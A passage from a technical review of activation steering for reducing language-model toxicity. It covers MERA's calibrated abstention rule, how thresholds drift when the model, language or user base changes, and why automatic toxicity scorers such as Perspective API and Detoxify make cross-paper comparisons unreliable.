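Otherwise it leaves h unchanged. The shortest route is along w, because moving at right angles to w has no effect on the estimate. Suppose w is (0.3, 0.4), h is (2, 1) and α is 0.5. The estimate is 1.0 and ‖w‖² is 0.25, so MERA subtracts 2w, or (0.6, 0.8). The new state is (1.4, 0.2), with an estimate of exactly 0.5. (The paper's shorter formula for the strength takes the larger of zero and (α − w·h)/‖w‖², which would cancel the push exactly when MERA needs it. It should take the smaller.)

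The threshold determines both whether to steer and how far, so there is no separate steering strength to choose. A state just above the threshold barely moves, which limits the harm from steering it by mistake.

To choose α, Hedström and colleagues try values between 0 and 1 on a calibration set of N labelled examples that the probe has not seen. For each value, they run the model with and without steering and record the change in accuracy. They keep only the values whose gain exceeds

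b = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

where K is the number of values they try and δ is the accepted risk of a false result. The margin b allows for luck in the sample, and it grows with K because the best of many candidates is more likely to owe its result to chance. They then use the value with the largest gain. If no value passes, MERA abstains, meaning that it never steers on that task.

With ten candidates and a δ of 0.01, the test requires a gain of 12.3 percentage points on a calibration set of 250 examples, and 6.2 points on one of 1,000. Showing a gain of one point would take about 38,000 examples. The true requirement may be higher, because the formula behind these figures is the standard one for quantities between 0 and 1, and steering can change the score on a single answer by −1, 0 or 1. For that range, the same inequality gives a margin twice as large.

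Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on 60 combinations of six small models, five tasks and two ways of reading the model's answer. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. For example, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% scores 0.5. MERA improved accuracy in 24 combinations, with scores of up to 0.87. It scored 0.00 in 34, as it would if it had abstained, and −0.01 in two. Uncalibrated steering with a logistic probe sometimes scored −1.00, meaning that accuracy fell to zero. Most of MERA's zeros came from exam questions, where the other steering methods rarely helped either.

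The abstention rule has not been comparably tested on toxicity, which Hedström and colleagues leave to future work. *In-Distribution Steering* points out that MERA is designed for tasks with labelled answers and does not directly address open-ended text. In the DSAS experiments, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied MERA's push to toxicity, but they varied α to trace the trade-off between toxicity reduction and damage, so they did not test the abstention rule.

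For toxicity, the calibration would have to compare whole replies with and without steering, and it would need many of them when toxicity is rare. If 4% of replies are toxic, removing all the toxicity lowers the rate by only four percentage points. With the same K and δ, even this perfect result would need about 2,400 calibration replies to pass. The calibration would also have to count damage to harmless text, or it would favour a very low α that steers nearly everything.

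### When the model, language or users change

MERA's guarantee holds only if the text in deployment resembles the calibration set. Other thresholds depend on the same assumption. AERIC, for example, caught a much smaller share of replies on HarmBench than of harmful replies in its calibration data.

A new model usually needs a new threshold. With the same 10% limit, AERIC's threshold was 1.39 for Qwen3-8B and 2.66 for Gemma-4-E4B. The probe itself may transfer better than its threshold. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a probe moved to another model kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC of that model's own probe, though it detected questions the model couldn't answer, not toxicity. But AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples. If every score in the new model were one unit higher, the AUROC would be the same, but the old threshold would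 produce more false alarms.

Steering can cause a similar shift within one model. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fit the DSAS gates on unaltered hidden states, but during generation each gate receives states already steered at earlier layers. They argue that this is harmless because states that look less toxic are steered less. With an on/off gate, though, early steering could move a toxic state below the threshold and switch off later steering too soon.

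Small differences in scores between languages or dialects can greatly change the false-alarm rate. Suppose the scores of harmless English replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold lies 2.33 above the mean, so that 1% of these replies trigger an alarm. If harmless replies in another language score 0.5 higher on average, 3.4% trigger an alarm, and if they score 1 higher, 9.2% do. This increase may not show in the overall false-alarm rate if most users write in English, so developers need to measure each language separately. The AERIC paper states that its results do not establish robustness across languages.

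A change of users can alter the base rate, the kind of text, or both. If only the base rate changes, the operator can correct the prior without retraining anything. When the toxic share falls from one in ten to one in 100, the prior odds fall from 1:9 to 1:99, so the likelihood ratio must be 11 times as high to justify intervening. If the new users also write differently, the likelihood ratios may be wrong, and the developers need new labelled examples. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold on ordinary prompts that did not involve coding and measured false alarms on coding prompts, so the 0.7% false-alarm rate already reflects a change in the kind of text.

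Recalibrating the threshold to a limit on false alarms is fairly easy because it needs only harmless replies, but very low limits require many of them. If none of 3,000 harmless replies triggers an alarm, the developers can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Between recalibrations, an operator can track the share of all replies that trigger an alarm, which requires no labels. If that share rises from 1% to 4%, either the text has become more toxic or the threshold no longer keeps false alarms within the limit, and reading a sample of the flagged replies should show which.

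## Whether the toxicity scores can be trusted

Almost every toxicity figure in this field comes from an automatic scorer, a classifier that rates finished text, because there is too much text for human raters. For example, Ko and colleagues' test of SASA on non-toxic prompts produced 250,000 continuations for each setting. The scorer's errors therefore affect the results, and some favour particular methods.

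### Three common scorers

Google's Jigsaw unit has run Perspective API as a free web service since 2017. According to *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), Jigsaw trains a multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, and then trains a smaller network for each language to imitate it.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that its training labels do not match its public definition of toxicity. The definition covers comments that are both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but Jigsaw's instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic if either condition held. The service also rates each text without the surrounding conversation and reads only the first 501 characters (a little over 100 tokens of English), so abuse near the end of a long reply would not affect the score.

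Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a higher toxicity score means the classifier is more certain, not that the text is more abusive. Average maximum toxicity averages these scores, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 doesn't show that the worst outputs became milder. Jigsaw also normalises the scores on a dataset in which half the texts are toxic, so they overstate the probability of toxicity in datasets where toxic text is rare.

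Researchers can download the other two scorers and keep a fixed copy of each. One is an English classifier based on RoBERTa, which Logacheva and colleagues published in 2022. It was trained on Jigsaw's toxic-comment data, as *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) notes. The other is Detoxify, an open-source package from Unitary, trained on comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. It covers seven languages, compared with 18 for Perspective API. Detoxify's documentation warns that it rates swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

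*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports that Detoxify also gives very different toxic texts nearly the same score, close to 1. One text that scored 0.9956 is fiction in which a character swears while talking about a murder. With such a scorer, a method that turned threats into mild insults might show no improvement.

### Changing scores and the end of Perspective API

Jigsaw retrains Perspective API without labelling the versions, so the same text can get a different score a year later. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% decrease, but these counts give 46%. Gehman and colleagues had chosen 25,000 sentences with scores of at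 least 0.75, but only 5,228 still scored that high.

The changes also affected comparisons between models and between detoxification methods. HELM, a public benchmark, had ranked 37 language models by the toxicity of their continuations. Rescoring the same continuations when HELM was about six months old produced 24 changes in the ranking, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Rescoring the same text from UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, lowered its average maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. But UDDIA compared less favorably with its rivals than before, because its developers had originally compared their then-new scores with rivals' scores from 2021.

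Mixing versions of the scorer causes another error. Many papers keep the 2020 labels for the prompts and score only the continuations with a newer version. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than scoring both with the same version, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the prompts labeled toxic in 2020 include thousands that the newer version rates as harmless.

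Drift probably explains a large discrepancy between the DExperts and SASA experiments. Both teams ran the unaltered GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts and drew 25 continuations of each. Liu and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.520 in 2021, and Ko and colleagues later measured 0.191. Differences in sampling may account for some of the gap. The unaltered model's toxicity probability in the SASA paper is even lower than that of GPT-2 Large with GeDi in the DExperts paper (0.217).

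Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service for Perspective API. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February 2026 and will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. From January 2027, other researchers will still be able to rerun SASA's code, but they will not be able to rescore old text with Perspective API to check the published scores, or measure a new method in the same way.

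Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers of a new scorer can run it on those texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. But the archive has no scores for new continuations, and a conversion between scorers that works on the archived texts might fail on text from a steered model. Teams that saved their continuations would be safest rescoring them with a downloadable classifier.

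Perspective API has no obvious successor. Hartmann and colleagues find that no available classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures and where that measure stops applying. For example, OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the model's name. Some researchers instead ask a general language model to judge toxicity. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) instructs the model to rate toxicity from 1 to 5 and to count overtly sexual content as toxic, so both the scale and the definition differ from Perspective API's.

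Such judges can agree with people on average and still miss a pattern. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, compared two ways of rewriting toxic sentences, one that edits only the offensive words and one that may rewrite everything. Thirty-one people rated the results for 60 sentences without knowing which was which. They preferred the full rewrite for 39 sentences and the narrow edit for 15. Nearly all the support for narrow edits came from the sentences that Park had classed as strongly toxic, where they won 14 to 13. On the milder ones they lost 26 to 1. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also preferred full rewrites overall, but their preferences barely differed between the two groups. (Both are old models, and newer ones may do better.)

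### Human ratings after detoxification

The best evidence for automatic scores comes from Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind. They detoxified a language model by filtering its training data, filtering its output and applying PPLM, separately and in combination. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. As the interventions grew stronger, the average human rating and the average Perspective score fell together, so the lower scores reflected a real drop in toxicity.

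The agreement between Perspective API and human raters did not hold for individual texts with high scores. Among continuations that Perspective API rated above 0.75, its average score stayed at about 0.85 as the intervention got stronger, while the average human rating fell almost to zero. After strong detoxification, most of the texts with high scores were false positives.

Base rates explain much of this. Suppose a scorer flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. A model generates 1,000 texts, and a detoxification method reduces the number of toxic ones from 200 to 10.

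| | Toxic texts | Correct flags | False flags | Measured toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 160 | 16 | 17.6% |
| After | 10 | 8 | 20 | 2.8% |

The scorer is as accurate as before, but 71% of its flags are now wrong. The measured improvement in this case is also too low, at 84% instead of the true 95%. Removing the last ten toxic texts would lower the measured rate only to 2%. A method could get below that only by avoiding harmless texts that the scorer flags. In one of DeepMind's most heavily filtered models, 30.2% of the continuations with toxicity scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay", so lowering the scores further could have meant writing less about gay people.

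Recent results are close to this range. With GAPS, the scorer flagged 24 of 5,000 continuations from Gemma-3 4B. Someone could read those 24 texts in a few minutes and count how many were abusive.

A scorer can also miss toxic text. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) tested two ways of suppressing toxic neurons and layers in five language models, across 90 configurations, using two safety evaluators. It concludes that tests with a single evaluator systematically underestimate toxicity. Two evaluators that miss different texts should catch more together than either one alone. But if a text counts as toxic when either evaluator flags it, the combined rate can never be lower than either separate rate, even if every additional flag is a false alarm. Only human labels can show how many of the additional texts are toxic.

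A conclusion about toxicity can hold even when the scorer changes. *Dr. Post-Training* compared ways of training a model to be less toxic, and scored the same continuations with four classifiers. Under all four, the versions that filtered their training updates by expected reward were far less toxic than standard training. But one version beat standard training by a factor of about four under one classifier and about ten under two others, so large differences between methods are more trustworthy than exact percentages.

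### When the detector and the scorer learn from the same comments

SASA learned its toxic direction from Jigsaw's comment dataset, and Ko and colleagues measured its success with Jigsaw's scorer. A detector trained this way can rely on the same cues as the scorer, such as swearwords. A method that uses the detector may then reduce the abuse that the scorer detects but not other abuse.

Suppose 100 texts include ten insults with swearwords, ten polite insults and five harmless texts with swearwords. The scorer reacts only to swearwords, so it flags 15 texts, although 20 are toxic. Method A also reacts only to swearwords and removes the same 15 texts. Method B removes half of each kind of insult and keeps the harmless texts.

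| | Toxic texts | Texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20 | 15 |
| Method A | 10 | 0 |
| Method B | 10 | 10 |

Both methods halve the real toxicity, but the measured reduction is 100% for A and 33% for B. If A replaced each insult that contains a swearword with a politely worded insult, its measured reduction would still be 100%, even though it would have removed no toxicity.

Using two different scorers does not solve this if both were trained on similar data. Singh and colleagues used the RoBERTa classifier to find the toxic words for subspace projection and Detoxify to score the results. The two classifiers differ in design, but both were trained on Jigsaw's comments. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues took the training examples for DSAS from RealToxicityPrompts, whose labels come from Perspective API, and also measured toxicity with a RoBERTa classifier. Welbl's team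 avoided using Perspective API to filter the model's output, but trained its replacement filter on comments that Jigsaw had annotated.

Hartmann and colleagues describe the problem as a loop in which Perspective API labels the data used to train a model and then evaluates that model. They include DExperts as an example, although Liu and colleagues trained it on human annotations of Jigsaw's comments, not on Perspective's scores. This makes DExperts a less circular case, because the annotators' judgements contain information that Perspective may not have learned.

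The measured gains still have some meaning despite the loop. DeepMind filtered training data with Perspective scores, and human raters also found the resulting models less toxic. Comparisons between methods that learned from the same comments, such as SASA and RAD, are also fairer than comparisons with a method that did not. The evidence for SASA's reduction in toxicity comes from Perspective API, so it is unknown how much of that reduction human raters would confirm.

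### What an independent test would need

Researchers should use a toxicity scorer whose training text and annotators were not used to build the method. They also shouldn't use that scorer to tune the method. If they try ten steering strengths and report the one with the lowest toxicity score, they are partly selecting for the scorer's mistakes. To avoid this, they could choose the strength with one scorer and report the result from another.

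Some of the judges must be human, and they must read texts with low scores too. Suppose a scorer flags 50 of 10,000 outputs and 40 of those are toxic, while 1% of the other 9,950 are also toxic. The scorer has then missed about 100 toxic texts, more than twice as many as it caught. A random sample of 300 unflagged texts would contain about three toxic ones, which is compatible with anything from about 20 to 290 among all 9,950. The raters therefore need either thousands of texts or a second detector to find likely misses. Researchers can sample more heavily from the suspicious texts and then weight the results to match the full set, as DeepMind's team did for texts with high Perspective scores.

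CausalDetox is a good example of how to run the rating. Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the outputs, did not tell raters which system produced each one, and asked about fluency as well as toxicity. But the evaluation was small, with each rater judging only 60 outputs in total.

The texts should also be long enough to judge. Most experiments stop after 20 tokens, which Welbl's team found could be too little context. Stopping mid-word can also create a swearword, as when "assistant" is cut to "ass". Human and automatic ratings agreed more closely on longer continuations.

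People will still disagree about what is toxic. Agreement among DeepMind's raters was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the raters found sarcasm, news about violence and quoted abuse especially hard to judge. A single average does not show how often raters disagreed, so researchers should report that too. Researchers should also publish the continuations with the scorer's version and the date, so that others can score them again.

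### Why the headline figures cannot be ranked

The main experiments on four of the methods differ in nearly everything that affects the score:

| Method | Prompts | Scorer | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | Non-toxic or challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts | Perspective API | Worst score of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts |
| GAPS | 500 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts | RoBERTa classifier | Share of continuations that are toxic, with ten per prompt |
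| DSAS | TET, a set written to provoke toxic text | RoBERTa classifier | Share of outputs that are toxic |
| Subspace projection | Challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts | Detoxify | Average score over continuations of 20 tokens |

GAPS's best toxicity score is 0.48%, and subspace projection's score on Mistral-7B is 31.4%. Most of that gap comes from the models rather than the methods, because the unaltered models started at 6.5% and 50.4%, respectively.

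The choice of summary can reverse a ranking even when everything else is the same. Suppose two methods each generate ten continuations of one prompt, and the same scorer rates them all:

| | Scores | Worst score | Share above 0.5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | One at 0.95, nine at 0.40 | 0.95 | 10% | 0.46 |
| Method B | Two at 0.60, eight at 0.10 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.20 |

Method B is better by the worst score, the measure used in the SASA paper, and by the average, which the work on subspace projection uses. Method A is better by the share of toxic outputs, which the GAPS and DSAS papers use. If the threshold is raised from 0.5 to 0.7, as in some studies, B is better by this measure as well, because none of its outputs count as toxic. If A's nine lower scores were 0.05 instead of 0.40, its average would be 0.14, lower than B's, but it would have the same number of toxic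 outputs.

Percentage reductions on different metrics are not comparable either. Suppose a method cuts each continuation's chance of being toxic from 10% to 5%. The toxicity rate falls by 50%, but the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 falls by only 22%, from 93% to 72%.

Rankings that combine toxicity with another quality depend on how much weight each receives. In Park's study, the narrow edit scored higher on 86.7% of a subset of 30 sentences when the automatic score measured only similarity to the original, and on 23.3% when it measured only the reduction in toxicity. Similarly, changing the limits on perplexity and MMLU in the DSAS and GAPS tests could change which method ranks first.

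Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems, since the paper uses the same prompts, scorer and summary for every method. Comparing methods across papers requires running them again side by side, as Saglam and Kalogerias did for SASA and RAD.

### Implicit toxicity and other languages

Toxicity scorers are least reliable on abuse that contains no offensive words. In the audit *Lost in Moderation*, for example, Perspective API missed about three quarters of ToxiGen's toxic statements. The audit also cites a similar failure on political incivility. When researchers compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human labels, the best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. Incivility differs slightly from what Perspective is meant to measure, but papers have used Perspective to measure it.

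Steering can change the kind of abuse in a model's output as well as the amount. SASA, for example, reweights tokens and can replace a swearword with a milder word in a sentence that is still hostile. If the scorer catches a smaller share of toxic texts after steering than before, the measured reduction will be too large. A constant miss rate would not distort the relative reduction. If the scorer caught a quarter of toxic texts both before and after steering, halving the real number would also halve the measured one.

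The same threshold can be stricter in one language than in another. *Toxic Bias* reports that Perspective API rates German text as much more toxic than text in other languages. On average, a moderator who relied on its scores would act against four times as many tweets and users in German as in English translations of the same tweets. A steering method that worked equally well in both languages would therefore probably leave more measured toxicity in German.

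Toxic text can also score too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that received a score of 0.10, while the same insult in English received 0.97. A model that often used this word in Hindi could pass a toxicity test without any steering. RealToxicityPrompts contains only English sentences, so results based on it cannot reveal either problem. Surana and colleagues, who also tested only in English, warn that their findings on DExperts may not hold in other languages.
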